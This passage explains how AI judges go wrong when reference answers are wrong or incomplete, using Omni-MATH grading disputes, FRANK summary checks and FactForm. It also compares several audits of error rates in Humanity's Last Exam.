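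A judge's accuracy on audio alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will follow a wrong label. The prompt's wording also affects how often it does so. In Billa's experiment on English and Japanese, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 19.0% of the time when the prompt said it might contain errors, and 3.8% when the prompt called it deliberately corrupted. Telling the model to write down what it heard before answering raised the rate to 33%.

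## Competition mathematics with wrong and incomplete answers in the key

In most experiments so far, researchers planted the wrong references themselves. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, came across real ones during ordinary grading. Two AI judges graded the same answers to competition mathematics problems, and experts then reviewed a sample of the cases where the judges disagreed. In some of those cases, the answer key was at fault.

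### How the answer key was checked

The problems come from *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,428 competition problems ranging from school contests to the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the 3,540 problems taken from contest websites and a community wiki, annotators mainly checked that the reference matched the source. The other 888 came from a forum where users post their own solutions. Gao and colleagues kept a forum problem only if they could collect at least three answers that agreed. Annotators then compared the dataset's answer with the forum's, and 146 of a final sample of 150 (97.3%) passed.

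These checks mostly show that the key matches its sources. If several forum users made the same mistake, their answers would agree and the mistake would enter the key.

Ballon and colleagues prepared a cleaned version, Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem statement twice, edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading, for example because a figure was missing. That left 4,181 problems. The team did not systematically check the reference answers, because some of the hardest problems had no independent source for the right answer.

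### The two judges

Omni-Judge is a small model that Gao and colleagues built for this benchmark. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 17,600 verdicts by GPT-4o. It agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of new verdicts and with human graders on 86% of a sample of 100. The 86% figure is reference-based, since the graders were told to rely mostly on the reference rather than their own judgment.

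GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Ballon and colleagues gave it a grading prompt adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions in many subjects. They say this prompt tells the judge to treat the reference as correct.

Omni-Judge probably had the same instruction. Ballon and colleagues used the prompt from Gao and colleagues' paper, and the grading prompt printed there includes the sentence "The reference answer is ALWAYS correct." Different instructions are therefore unlikely to explain why the two judges treated wrong references differently.

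### Who was wrong when the judges disagreed

Five models answered the 4,181 problems, and the expert review covered GPT-5's answers. The judges gave GPT-5 similar scores, 84.5% from GPT-5 mini and 83.5% from Omni-Judge, but they disagreed on 338 answers, about 8% of the total. If both judges returned a verdict on every answer, the disagreements almost cancelled out, with Omni-Judge rejecting about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepting about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

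Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 disagreements and decided which judge was wrong. The counts below use their decisions, which were based on mathematical correctness.

| Disagreements reviewed | Omni-Judge wrong | GPT-5 mini wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reference or question | 5 | 9 |
| No fault found in the dataset | 81 | 3 |
| Total | 86 | 12 |

(The totals have a published margin of ±1 and add up to 98, so the experts apparently left a couple of cases undecided.)

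In difficult cases, the mathematicians consulted a panel of AI models that included GPT-5, whose answers they were checking. This could have biased some decisions in GPT-5's favour, although the worked example below is easy to verify by hand.

### What the 96.4% error rate measures

Ballon and colleagues report that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. This figure excludes cases with a faulty reference or question, and it matches 81 errors in the remaining 84 cases. It therefore does not measure how Omni-Judge handles a wrong reference.

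This figure covers only the cases where the two judges disagreed, so it doesn't measure Omni-Judge's error rate across all verdicts. When two judges disagree about a clear-cut answer, exactly one is wrong, so a high error rate for one in these cases means a low rate for the other. If the 100 reviewed cases are typical of the 338 disagreements, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 290 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 7%, and GPT-5 mini on about 40, or 1%. Both estimates omit any answers that the two judges misgraded in the same way.

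Most of Omni-Judge's errors were failures to recognise whether two expressions are equal. The experts gave this reason 75 times, compared with 10 for not following instructions properly and 2 for extracting the wrong final answer. (Some errors evidently had more than one reason.)

One problem asks for the height of a cone-shaped flask. The reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6, and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. These are equal because 1/2 equals 3/6. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer and attributed the difference to a mistake in handling the formulas. GPT-5 mini rewrote 1/2 as 3/6 and accepted the answer.

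Other cases were much harder. In one, a judge had to recognise that

⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ = min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

where the brackets on the left mean rounding up to a whole number. For n = 4, the left side is 20/3 rounded up, or 7, and the right side is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1, also 7. The two mathematicians needed the AI panel's help to prove that the expressions are always equal. GPT-5 mini correctly treated them as equivalent.

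For all five models, the gap between the two judges' scores was largest on the hardest quarter of the problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini was the judge, but Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first when Omni-Judge was.

### Eleven wrong or incomplete references

Of the 100 disagreements, 14 involved a fault in the dataset. Eleven had a wrong or incomplete reference, and three had an ambiguous question that the cleaning had missed.

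Ballon and colleagues selected these 11 cases from problems on which the judges disagreed, so the cases do not give an error rate for the answer key. Faulty references may be more common among those problems than elsewhere, because when a correct response contradicts the key, a judge that follows references is likely to disagree with one that behaves erratically. But the review could not find wrong references in problems where the judges agreed. If both judges rejected a correct answer for contradicting the key, or both accepted a wrong answer that matched it, the experts never saw the problem.

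If the sample's 11% rate held for all 338 disagreements, about 37 of them would involve a bad reference, or 0.9% of the 4,181 problems. The whole key would then contain at least that many bad references, and possibly more, because nobody reviewed the roughly 3,840 problems on which the judges agreed.

### A problem with infinitely many solutions

One incomplete reference answer is for a problem from a United States team selection test. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3).

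All four work. For (3, 1), mn − 1 is 2 and m² + n² is 10, which is 5 × 2. But (9, 2) also works, because mn − 1 is 17 and

9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17

GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all the pairs of positive integers that satisfy

m² + n² = 5(mn − 1)

There are infinitely many of them. The proof, in a slightly simpler form than GPT-5's, begins by calling the quotient k:

m² + n² = k(mn − 1)

Since m² + n² is at least 2mn, k must be at least 3. Now take a solution in which m is at least as large as n, keep n fixed, and write the equation as a quadratic in m:

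m² − knm + (n² + k) = 0

The two roots of this quadratic add to kn, so if m is a whole number, the other root, kn − m, is too. It is also positive, because the product of the roots, n² + k, is positive. Replacing m with n on the left side gives 2n² − k(n² − 1), which is negative whenever n is at least 2, so n lies between the two roots and the other root is smaller than n.

Any solution in which both numbers are at least 2 therefore leads to a smaller solution with the same k. This can't continue forever, so it must end at a pair containing 1. If n = 1, then m − 1 must divide m² + 1. Since m² + 1 = (m − 1)(m + 1) + 2, m − 1 must also divide 2, so m is 2 or 3, and k is 5 in both cases. Each step keeps k the same, so k is 5 for every solution.

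Running the process backwards produces the solutions that the key omits. Each pair (m, n) with m larger than n leads to a larger pair, (5m − n, m):

(2, 1) → (9, 2) → (43, 9) → …

(3, 1) → (14, 3) → (67, 14) → …

The solution stored with the key uses the same method but reaches the wrong conclusion. It shows that the pair with the smallest sum must contain 1, then lists the pairs containing 1 as if they were the only solutions. The problem's request for the pairs "in explicit form" suggests that some are missing, because that wording would be odd if there were only four.

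### How each judge reached its verdict

GPT-5 mini marked the answer incorrect. Its explanation listed pairs from GPT-5's infinite family that were not in the reference, such as (2, 9), (9, 2) and (3, 14), and treated them as evidence against the response. These pairs were correct solutions missing from the key, and checking one would have required only the arithmetic shown above for (9, 2).

Omni-Judge marked the answer correct. It described GPT-5's equation as an accurate account of all the pairs, noted that the four reference pairs were among its solutions, and concluded that the response "shares the same meaning as the reference solution". Its explanation doesn't mention that the reference is incomplete, and Ballon and colleagues say it reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

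Omni-Judge's reasoning would also justify accepting a wrong answer. A response claiming that all pairs of positive integers work would also include the four reference pairs, but (2, 2) does not work because 3 does not divide 8. Omni-Judge's explanation may not show how it reached its verdict, since the prompt's format puts the verdict before the justification.

GPT-5 mini was right only by the reference-based standard, and Omni-Judge only by the truth-based standard. Omni-Judge accepted a correct answer by mistaking it for the key's answer, not by overruling the key. Krumdick and colleagues also saw this happen.

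The same reference could also lead the judges to accept a wrong answer. Both would probably accept a response that lists only the key's four pairs, and a review of disagreements would not find the error because the judges agreed.

Across the 14 cases with a faulty reference or question, GPT-5 mini was wrong nine times and Omni-Judge five. This difference is too small to show that Omni-Judge, the weaker judge, handles bad references better. If each case were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. GPT-5 mini's five correct verdicts also do not show that it noticed any errors, because some of the responses may have been wrong in a different way from the reference.

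GPT-5 mini's greater ability did not reliably protect it from bad references. It was much better at telling whether two answers matched, but in the integer problem this led it to reject a correct answer.

### Questions that the reference cannot settle

The 247 tagged problems show how a reference answer can mislead a judge even when it was correct in the original competition. Sixty-one of them originally included an image, which is missing from Omni-MATH in most cases. For 28 of these, GPT-5 said it did not have enough information, and it often asked for the missing figure. A manual check confirmed that the text alone did not determine the answer, so GPT-5's response was correct for the question it received.

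GPT-5 mini nevertheless marked all 28 of these responses incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect. A definite reference answer makes a question look solvable, which may be why the judges did not account for the missing figure. They also had to compare each response with the reference, and "not enough information" does not match a number.

Another 115 problems ask for a proof. Gao and colleagues had told their annotators to discard such problems, but many remained. Their references, such as "Yes, proven", contain nothing a judge could use to check a proof.

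One of these problems, from the Putnam competition for university students, asks for a proof that a certain integral is zero inside at least one circle of a given size and distance from the origin. GPT-5 proved it by moving the circle around the origin. The integral averages to zero over a full turn and changes continuously, so it must be zero at some position of the circle. GPT-5 then gave "True" as its final answer.

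The reference was "Proven: such a circle S exists." Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer of "True" on the grounds that it had a different meaning and that GPT-5 had not shown that the circle exists. The response did contain the proof, but the prompt printed in Gao and colleagues' paper includes an instruction to compare final answers without considering the intermediate steps. Under that instruction, a response with an invalid proof could pass if it ended with the right phrase.

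A further 54 problems ask for an estimate and award points for closeness. In one, contestants estimate how many whole numbers up to a million are "almost-square", meaning that they are the product of two whole numbers of similar size. The exact count is 130,348, and GPT-5 answered 143,498. Under the contest's scoring rule, this earns

25 − 65 × (143,498 − 130,348) / 130,348 ≈ 18.44

out of 20 points. Omni-Judge marked it incorrect because it differed from the exact count. GPT-5 mini also rejected many strong estimates, even though the scoring rule usually appeared in the question.

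The experts also reviewed 176 disagreements between the judges on tagged problems, this time for all five models. Omni-Judge was wrong in 64.8% of them and GPT-5 mini in 6.8%. The rest were too ambiguous to decide or had no reference answer. GPT-5 mini was clearly the better judge here too, but these percentages leave out the failures the judges shared, including 27 of the 28 responses about missing figures.

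Ballon and colleagues recommend allowing verdicts other than correct and incorrect, such as partial credit or abstention, and using several judges for contested answers. Partial credit would help with the estimates. Extra judges would help with expressions that are hard to compare, but might not help when the reference is wrong. If three judges had followed the key as GPT-5 mini did on the integer problem, they would have outvoted Omni-Judge and rejected the correct answer.

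## News summaries judged against a reference that omits facts

Unlike the competition key, which mistakenly listed only four of infinitely many solutions, a news summary leaves out most of the article on purpose, and two good summaries can select different facts. In a paper dated October 2026, Kumar and colleagues describe what happened when a judge checked a summary against another correct summary of the same article.

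### The summaries and their labels

The summaries come from FRANK, a dataset that Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) describe in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Early summarisation models wrote the summaries from two collections of news articles. Summaries in the first collection average three sentences, and those in the second have one. Three annotators checked each sentence against the article, and on average 91% of them agreed with the majority.

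FRANK treats the article as the truth. In one of the paper's examples, an article mentions that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, but not where. A summary sentence saying that China has started trials is an error under FRANK's rules, even if it is true. The FRANK figures below are truth-based in this sense.

Kumar and colleagues used 310 summaries with 632 labelled sentences, 320 with an error and 312 without. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw each summary with the article, with a human-written reference summary, with both or with neither. It listed the errors it found three times, and a small language model matched the reported errors to sentences. A sentence counted as rejected if any of the three lists reported an error in it.

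### What the reference did to the judge's accuracy

A judge that rejects every sentence catches every error, so the share of errors caught means little by itself. Kumar and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of unsupported sentences rejected + share of supported sentences accepted) / 2

A judge that rejects every sentence scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. When given the article, the judge rejected 84.4% of the unsupported sentences and accepted 69.5% of the supported ones, for a score of about 0.77.

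| Judge sees the summary and | Unsupported sentences rejected | Supported sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The article improved the judge's accuracy by reducing false rejections, but adding the reference brought most of them back. With both texts, the judge caught about 28 more errors than with the article alone, but it also rejected about 120 more supported sentences. This erased about three-quarters of the article's gain in balanced accuracy.

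Giving the judge only the reference worked no better than giving it nothing, and the small difference between the two may be due to chance. Two repeat runs of the conditions with a reference gave almost the same results, 0.551 to 0.555 for the reference alone and 0.619 to 0.627 for both texts.

### How a true reference causes false rejections

This example is made up and does not come from FRANK. An article describes a fire at a town library on Tuesday night. Everyone got out safely, faulty wiring caused the fire, and repairs will take six months. The reference summary reads: "A fire damaged the town library on Tuesday. Nobody was hurt." A model writes a three-sentence summary.

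| Sentence in the model's summary | In the article? | In the reference? | Verdict based on the article | Verdict based on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fire damaged the library. | Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| Faulty wiring caused the fire. | Yes | No | Accept | Reject |
| Repairs will take two years. | No | No | Reject | Reject |

The reference is true, but it does not mention the wiring or the repairs. A judge that treats it as a full list of the facts finds no support for either sentence, so it rejects the true one along with the false one. This fits the high rejection rates in both columns of the results.

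A judge that also has the article could look up the wiring. Kumar and colleagues' interpretation is that it often relies on the reference instead, because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article. With both texts, the judge rejected 70% of supported sentences, which is closer to the 85% it rejected with only the reference than to the 31% it rejected with only the article. However, it rejected 80% with neither text, so this comparison does not show that the reference's omissions caused the rejections. A more direct test would compare rejection rates for supported sentences that the reference mentions and supported sentences that it omits.

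Another of their experiments supports the explanation better. It used answers that AI systems had written from retrieved passages, in which people had marked the errors. When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it caught 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. When it saw the source without those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled. A short text can therefore be enough if it is selected for the claims being checked, but the writer of a reference summary selects facts without knowing what those claims will be.

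Pooling three lists inflates the number of rejections in the FRANK experiment. If the lists were independent, pooled rates of 70% and 31% would correspond to about 33% and 12% in a single list. The matching was lenient too. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated a sample of it, the share of errors counted as caught fell by about 20 percentage points, both with and without the article. Neither problem explains why adding the reference more than doubled the false rejections, but the result comes from one judge and one set of summaries.

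Automatic scoring had a similar weakness before AI judges. Pagnoni and colleagues tested three standard programs that score a summary by its word overlap with a reference. The scores had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.14 with human judgments of factual accuracy. The best program they tested compared the summary with the article instead of a reference, but its correlation was still weak, at 0.27.

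References can still help on some open-ended tasks. Shi and colleagues found that they helped judges choose the better of two responses. Those judges may have penalized both responses for including a fact missing from the reference, leaving the choice unchanged.

### Questions with a single correct answer

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite effect on factual questions. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) pairs each question with background text, a right answer and a plausible false answer written by ChatGPT. One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". Kumar and colleagues used 500 such pairs. In the figures below, the dataset's right answers count as the truth.

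| Judge sees the question, the response and | False answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| The background text | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| The reference | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |

Adding the reference to the background text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051, to about 0.90. Two repeat runs gave similar results.

Kumar and colleagues caution that part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because every right answer in the test repeats the reference. Matching "Conservative" to "Conservative" requires no knowledge of the Royal Spa Centre. They consider the rejection of false answers a fairer comparison, and on that measure the reference leads the background text by only about three points. About three-quarters of its lead in balanced accuracy comes from accepting more right answers.

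A program that checked for identical text should score close to 1.0 on this test, so 0.919 is not especially impressive. The judge still accepted 12% of the false answers. Some of these may have been near matches, since Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT for several kinds of false answer, including ones that were too general or too specific.

The judge's own knowledge may also have acted like a wrong reference. Without the background text or the reference, it rejected 54% of right answers when it was given the question but only 20% when it was given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject responses that differed from it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

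### Short answers that the references omit

A short factual question can have correct answers that its references omit. In a study by Feng and colleagues, judges gave such answers average scores of about 0.3. Among 624 answers, a judge that saw only the references was too strict on 66 and too lenient on 5. Most of the strict errors involved incomplete references. All the figures from this study measure judgments against the truth.

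In their main test, Feng and colleagues told the three reference-only judges not to treat an answer's absence from the references as evidence that it was false. The judges still took away 16% to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved, on average. The instruction did not solve the problem, although the study did not test the judges without it.

Such errors can affect confidence estimates as well as benchmark scores. In a pilot, Feng and colleagues graded answers by exact text matching, which rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. They then used grades of this kind to adjust how confident two models were in their answers. For every 100 answers, a system that withheld those with confidence below 80% would withhold 57 more correct answers after the adjustment, but only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the confidence estimates lost less accuracy,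 and the loss may have been due to chance.

### How FactForm scores an answer

The proposed remedy, FactForm, has the judge fill in a fixed form, and a program converts its choices into a score. An answer that matches a reference scores 1. Otherwise, it scores 1 if the Wikipedia note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, an answer that is only less precise than the reference scores 0.85, and one that gives only some of the requested items scores 0.6. If the answer is different from the reference, the judge relies on its own knowledge, and the answer scores 0.75 if the judge considers it correct, 0.5 if the judge is unsure and 0 if the judge considers it incorrect. A false statement about the thing asked reduces the score to a quarter.

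The final score is

s = 0.9B + 0.1h

where B is the score from the form and h is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The table shows four answers from the main test. The reference-only judge in it gives a plain verdict of correct (1) or incorrect (0).

| Question | Response | Reference | Reference-only judge | FactForm | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city in Ohio | Columbus | Cleveland | 0 | 1.00 | Correct |
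| Where in Australia Dame Edna Everage comes from | Melbourne | Moonee Ponds | 0 | 0.98 | Correct |
| Beaufort number for a gale | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0.98 | Incorrect |
| Team nicknamed the "Black Caps" | New Zealand Cricket | New Zealand national cricket team | 0 | 0.02 | Correct |

The reference answer "Cleveland" is outdated, so it is wrong. "Moonee Ponds" is incomplete because it is a suburb of Melbourne, and "Melbourne" is also correct. The note supported the response "Melbourne", so B was 1, and an h of about 0.8 gives the final value of 0.98. FactForm made mistakes in the other two rows. In one, a loosely worded note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9. In the other, the judge interpreted "New Zealand Cricket" too literally.

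FactForm's advantage came from answers that the dataset's original labels mark incorrect. On these, its error, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, was 15.6%, compared with 31.6% to 34.6% for the reference-only judges. On answers that the labels mark correct, the plain-verdict judge had a lower error than FactForm, 19.2% against 24.4%. Over all answers, FactForm's AUROC was 98.5%, and the best reference-only judge's was 93.0%.

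The retrieved facts account for only part of the gain. Giving the same notes to the reference-only judges reduced their overall error from 11.2–11.6% to 9.5–9.7%. FactForm's error was 8.7% without the notes and 7.7% with them. FactForm probably did better partly because it let the judge use its own knowledge, while the other prompts restricted it to the supplied evidence.

The advantage also depended on the judge, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main results. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had an error of 7.1%, compared with about 5% for the reference-only judges, though this difference may be due to chance. These figures cover only the 285 answers that every method scored, which leaves out many of the harder ones because Terra declined to score them under the reference-only prompts. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer, $0.0034 versus $0.0008.

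### Omissions that lead to false acceptances

In the library example, the reference omits a fact that supports the response, so a judge that treats the reference as complete rejects a true sentence. An omission can also make a judge too lenient, as happened when Shah and colleagues gave their judges a record of internet standards that omitted facts counting against the response. With a correct record, all four judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations.

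With the incomplete record, the judges missed 77 outdated citations and gave no sign of a problem for 75 of them. Shah and colleagues then let the judges report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, which suggests it had detected many of the conflicts but had no suitable way to report them. Gemma 4 26B used the option three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude Opus 4.5 not at all.

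## How many answers are wrong in Humanity's Last Exam and other benchmarks

Ballon and colleagues found wrong references by reviewing cases where two judges disagreed, but auditors have to check every question or a random sample to estimate the error rate of a whole answer key. Several groups have audited Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. Their estimates of the share of faulty items range from about 15% to 29%. The estimates differ partly because the groups examined different questions and counted different things as faults.

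### How the organisers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors supplied an answer and a detailed explanation with each question. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

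Before human review, the organisers tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, plus two other versions of o1 if the question had no image. A question that asked for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model chose the right option, because that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human review reduced these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the public questions and a private set.

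A model "failed" a question if its response did not match the contributor's answer, which nobody had yet verified. If the contributor had made a mistake and the models answered correctly, the test counted the models as wrong and let the question through.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but their instructions suggested spending only three to five minutes on each question, according to the benchmark's original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They did not have to check an answer that would take more than five minutes to work out. The 2026 paper confirms that they mainly checked whether a question met the guidelines, not whether the explanation was fully accurate. It also describes HLE's solutions as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", which is hard to reconcile with the five-minute limit. After the release, the organisers invited the public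 to report errors and checked each report, consulting the question's author where appropriate.

HLE's standard grading procedure does not account for the remaining errors. The judge is o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt includes the instruction "do not attempt to solve the problem" and tells it not to argue for any answer other than the reference.

### Why the filter concentrates errors

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have wrong references. For 760 of the 950 sound questions (80%), at least one test model answers correctly, so the filter removes those and keeps 190. No model's answer matches a wrong reference, so all 50 of those questions remain. The filtered set has 240 questions, and the share with wrong references has risen from 5% to 21%.

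In general, if a share e of the submitted references is wrong and the models answer a share p of the sound questions correctly, the share of wrong references after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

The table gives the result for several starting values. All of them are illustrative, since nobody has measured the error rate among HLE's submissions.

| Wrong references before filtering (e) | p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 90% |
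|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |

The error rate rises with p because filtering with better models removes more of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. A benchmark meant to stay difficult for strong models therefore needs more careful checking than an ordinary exam.

The denominator in the formula is the share of all submitted questions that pass the filter. For HLE, 13,000 passes from 70,000 attempts is about 19%. If every attempt had been a separate question, the filter would have made wrong references about 5.4 times as common, so a starting error rate of just under 3% would have risen to 15%. But the attempts probably include several versions of some questions, because the organisers encouraged contributors to modify a question that models had got right by faulty reasoning.

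The formula also assumes that models never match a wrong reference, but they occasionally do. In Ma and colleagues' tests of tool calls, a model independently reproduced 8% of the wrong values in one benchmark. If the test models had matched 10% of the wrong references in the example above, the filter would have removed 5 of the 50, leaving a rate of 45/235, or 19%. The choice of e or p affects the result much more. Human review should lower the rate further, but five minutes is a short time to find a mistake in a graduate-level derivation.

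Ambiguous questions can pass the filter in the same way. If a question has two defensible answers and the contributor lists only one, the models may all give the other and appear to fail.

### FutureHouse's check against published research

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published the first prominent audit in July 2025, covering HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), an AI agent called Crow, based on FutureHouse's PaperQA2 software, compared the answers and explanations with the scientific literature, and independent experts also assessed them.

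Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers (FutureHouse's more exact figure was 29% ± 3.7 percentage points) and supported about 50%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* called the contradicted answers "incorrect or misleading", a looser description than FutureHouse's criterion, which was conflict with published evidence.

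The margin of error does not cover mistakes in the literature or in how the auditors read it. An answer that conflicts with one paper may agree with a better one. Agreement with the literature does not prove an answer correct, but it is better evidence than the contributor's explanation alone.

FutureHouse blamed the selection process because it thought the filter and the short reviews favoured trick questions and trivia, such as one asking which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year, as a share of the planet's matter. It also found explanations that misapplied official standards or overlooked important research. FutureHouse then released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that both Crow and human experts had validated.

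### The benchmark authors' own estimates

The 2026 paper gives two estimates of its own for different parts of HLE. One, for the whole public set, is 15.4%. The organisers recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve a sample of 200 questions. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The organisers used the results to remove or revise similar questions elsewhere in the set, then repeated the exercise with 200 new questions. If the final estimate rests on the second sample alone, its margin of error is about five percentage points.

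The other estimate, about 18%, comes from a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the area that FutureHouse had criticised, so it is not an estimate for HLE as a whole. Several experts reviewed each question. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues consider that rule close to FutureHouse's method and the resulting rate close to its result.

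They argue that the lower figure is fairer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others doubted. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not find the answer. And some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but outside reviewers had looked for an answer that would be right without the list.

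These objections probably account for some of FutureHouse's 29%. A rule that needs only one dissenter flags more sound questions than a rule that requires consensus. If each of three reviewers independently objected to 3% of sound questions, at least one would object to about 9% of them. But requiring consensus can hide real errors, because a question's author has reasons to defend it and a student may defer to a specialist who is wrong. An answer that rests on unpublished experiments is hard for anyone else to verify, even if it is right.

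Both figures are rates of expert disagreement, not error rates, since experts can disagree about a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The authors compare their rates with disagreement on other well-known benchmarks, but some of those benchmarks are about everyday pictures and short passages of text, where some disagreement is normal, whereas each HLE question is supposed to have a single answer that experts can agree on.

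### A physics audit

Physicists found a similar error rate in another part of HLE. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, who also contributed to HLE, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed reliable questions to test ways of checking models' reasoning. They started with 228 questions in physics and related subjects, then removed those that had images, were multiple-choice or needed little multi-step reasoning. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of the remaining 99 questions.

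The 99 questions were not a random sample of HLE, or even of its physics questions. But they have exact answers that usually require a derivation, so errors are easier to establish than in questions about obscure facts.

The researchers also dropped 11 questions during labelling, for reasons including contradictions and multiple defensible answers. Three described invented universes whose rules were too loose to determine one answer. Another used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles before it breaks. The reference answer was based on a maximum of 10⁷ cycles, but 10⁶ is equally standard.

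The choice of cycle count can make a large difference. Under Basquin's law, the stress that a material can survive is proportional to N^b, where N is the number of cycles and b is a negative number. If b is −0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the limit at 10⁶ cycles is 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times the limit at 10⁷. A judge would probably reject an answer 26% away from the reference, even though the model had made no mistake.

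### HLE-Verified and its revised answers

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), sorts all 2,500 questions into three groups. The first version, from February 2026, has 641 accepted questions, 1,170 revised and 689 uncertain. A later version has 668 accepted, 1,143 revised and 689 uncertain.

In the first of two stages, outside specialists assessed each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several leading models then attempted each question up to eight times, and a model compared their answers with the reference. Internal experts used the specialists' assessments and these comparisons to decide whether to accept the question unchanged.

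In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that looked faulty but fixable, and models generated further suggestions. Internal experts chose or wrote the final version, keeping it as close as possible to what the original question was meant to test. Questions they could not settle went into the uncertain group, with a note of the reason and the kind of expertise needed.

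These counts do not mean that only a quarter of HLE's answers are right. Zhai and colleagues accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, not just because they found no error. Many of the revisions also changed only the explanation, which the judge never sees, so they do not affect a model's score.

In the first version, 624 of the 1,170 revised items had a change to the question or the answer, and the other 546 had a change only to the explanation. At most 624 answers, or 25% of HLE, were therefore changed. Most of the 624 changes probably involve the answer, because Zhai and colleagues found many more faulty answers than faulty questions. Some of the question edits only fixed notation. In computer science, for example, 92% of the faults in questions were formatting errors.

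Incorrect answers made up about 90% of the recorded answer faults, ranging from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The remaining faults were incomplete, ambiguous or badly formatted answers.

The share of HLE items with a fault that required changing the question or answer could be anywhere from 25%, if every uncertain item is sound, to 53%, if every one is faulty. It was 34% among the 1,811 items that the auditors settled, but the uncertain items may not resemble those. Uncertainty was especially common in physics, engineering and the humanities. In mathematics, the auditors could usually reach a decision, and they judged the answer wrong in 35% to 40% of the items that had failed the first stage.

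| Audit | Questions examined | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology, without images | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Benchmark authors | Sample from the whole public set | Expert disagreement after discussion | 15.4% |
| Benchmark authors | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Expert disagreement among several reviewers | About 18% |
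| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 selected physics questions | Answer incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Question or answer needed a change | 25%, with 28% undecided |

### A disputed answer about speculative decoding

One of the published revisions concerns speculative decoding, a way to make language models write faster. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the larger target model checks them together. The target accepts a proposed token t with probability

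r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

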